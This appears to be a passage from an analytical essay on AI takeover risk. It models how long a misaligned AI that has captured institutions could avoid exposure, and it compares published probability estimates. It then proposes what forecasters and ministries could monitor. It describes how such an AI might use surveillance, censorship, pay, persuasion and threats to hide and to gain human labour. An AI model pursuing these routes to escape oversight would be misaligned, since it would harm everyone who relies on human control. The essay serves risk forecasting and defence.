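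The risk of exposure could also rise. Each year adds people who have lost out from the AI's decisions, retired officials who might compare notes, and records for an investigator to find. If the risk started at 1% a month and rose by one percentage point each year, the AI would have a 16% chance of going five years without exposure, compared with 55% at a constant 1%.

AI surveillance could help a misaligned AI find people who suspected it, and censorship could stop those people from reaching anyone else. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Their answers concern states in general,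 so they don't show how well an AI could hide, but they do suggest that some countries may have fewer journalists, courts and opposition parties able to expose one.

Uncertainty about the exposure risk also affects the result. Suppose we think it is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a month. The AI's chance of lasting ten years is 30% at the lower risk and 0.2% at the higher one, for an average of about 15%. Using the average exposure risk of 3% a month would instead give 2.6%. A forecaster who uses one best guess for r will therefore tend to underestimate the long-term risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that people are bad at discovering hidden AIs.

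The model's endpoint is also only approximate. An AI might become impossible to remove before machines are self-sufficient, for instance if it had enough weapons to protect its data centres and enough people willing to work for it. It might also remain vulnerable afterwards, since machines that could survive without people could still lose a war against them.

### How published estimates treat the physical step

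Carlsmith's report is an early attempt to break the risk into steps and give each a probability. He considers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, and assigns these probabilities to what might happen by 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps are true:

1. People will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
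3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the estimate unstable, and using low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without changing the individual figures.

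The fifth step contains both thresholds. Carlsmith notes that manufacturing can require infrastructure people would notice, and that an AI could control automated factories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. He also lists ways an AI might get human labour, including pay, promises, persuasion and threats. But he gives no separate probability for any of this, so we can't tell how much his estimate depends on robots.

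Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step could reflect different views. One person might give an AI a 50% chance of capturing enough institutions and an 80% chance of then lasting until it no longer needed people. Another might reverse those figures. Both get 40%, but even perfect robots could raise the first person's estimate only to 50%, while they could raise the second person's to 80%. With Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged, the total risk would then be about 6% for the first person and 10% for the second.

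The sixth step also depends on what disempowerment means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales's argument that many forms of disempowerment might fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's 95% estimate covers only the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, so it shouldn't be applied to an AI that dominates one government for a few years.

Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research assumes a takeover has succeeded. His 25% chance of extinction includes the 15 percentage points from industrial expansion, about 5 from killing that helps the AI take or keep power, and about 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. Multiplying his 25% by the 5.4% chance of disempowerment that Carlsmith's first five steps imply would give a little over a 1% chance of extinction by this route. This figure is only illustrative, because Greenblatt and Carlsmith define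 their outcomes differently and Carlsmith later raised his total.

Greenblatt's figure is lower than it would otherwise be because he thinks an AI with that much power could easily keep people alive. Doing so would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them. He puts the chance that an AI has such a concern, and that it is enough, at about 70%. One reader objected that a billionth of those resources could still be an entire galaxy, which an AI with only a slight preference for saving people might rather use for something else. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35%, up from about 25%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

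He counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so his estimate gives little information about when machines would replace people. If an AI ruled through human institutions for a century before its industry killed everyone, that would count the same as extinction in the first year. He also thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what people do, since disempowerment would be very bad even if everyone survived.

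In his reply, Levin instead estimates a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin says that his figures imply about 89% expected deaths if AI takes over, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The 89% seems to follow only if "takeover" means the 37% of cases in which AI kills more than 1% of people. If half the population dies on average in the middle group of cases, expected deaths are 33 out of 37, or 89%. An AI that ruled through ministries and killed hardly anyone would then fall into the other 63%, along with futures in which nothing went wrong. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from what each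 counts as a takeover.

Expert surveys have similar limits. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which excludes a bloodless takeover. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The rapid scenario assumes that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, so we can't tell from the difference between 2% and 10% how much robots contribute to the risk. A third scenario, in which AI matches the best humans at mental tasks but robots are still clumsy, would help separate the effects of mental and physical ability. The institute has surveyed the panel about robotics, but in a different round.

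In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. One reader thought this definition would capture about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI, because an AI that took over might well leave many people alive and the economy growing. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but they found takeover hard to define and the question was imperfect. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

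Asking about each step is difficult partly because it would make a survey long and lose many respondents. But leaving the steps out annoys some respondents. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey, later regretted taking part and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers are concerned. A general question can show whether they are concerned, but not which threshold they are worried about.

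### What forecasters should watch

The two thresholds suggest different things to measure, and each affects a different part of the model.

| What to watch | What it affects | A worrying change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | The chance of capturing institutions | More orders, budgets and promotions take effect without anyone reading them |
| Independent checking of instructions | The exposure risk | The same AI drafts instructions and verifies them |
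| Robot output | The length of the gap | Factories and mines buy robots in rapidly growing numbers |
| People needed per unit of AI | The length of the gap, and how many people an AI must deceive, pay or coerce | Fewer workers can keep the same number of chips running |

Robot output is the easiest of these to follow, because companies report sales and several research firms count them. It is most useful for forecasting extinction and gives little warning of institutional capture, which could happen while robots are still rare. The number of people needed per unit of AI would be more informative, since it also reflects human work that robots can't yet do, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

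Delegated authority is harder to measure. A ministry could record how often staff change or reject an AI's drafts, and how many decisions they could still make if it were switched off, rather than count users. A low rejection rate might only mean that the drafts were good, so the ministry would also have to plant errors and see whether staff caught them. Checking works only if staff can confirm an instruction through people or records that the AI doesn't control.

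Cotra thinks that asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient helps even with forecasting near-term takeover attempts. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that an AI model attempting a takeover that summer would be trying to depend less on people, and that observers could watch for signs of this. But observers who watched only for those signs could miss an AI that first tried to gain influence over officials and left the robots to companies already building them.

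The model also suggests that precautions would help most if they prevented capture. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of capturing institutions, an exposure risk of 1% a month and a two-year gap. The risk of a lasting takeover is then about 16%. Doubling either the gap or the exposure risk would reduce it to about 12%, while halving the chance of capture would reduce it to 8%. Doubling the gap could also require several industries in different countries to automate more slowly, whereas a single ministry could start checking its instructions more carefully this year.
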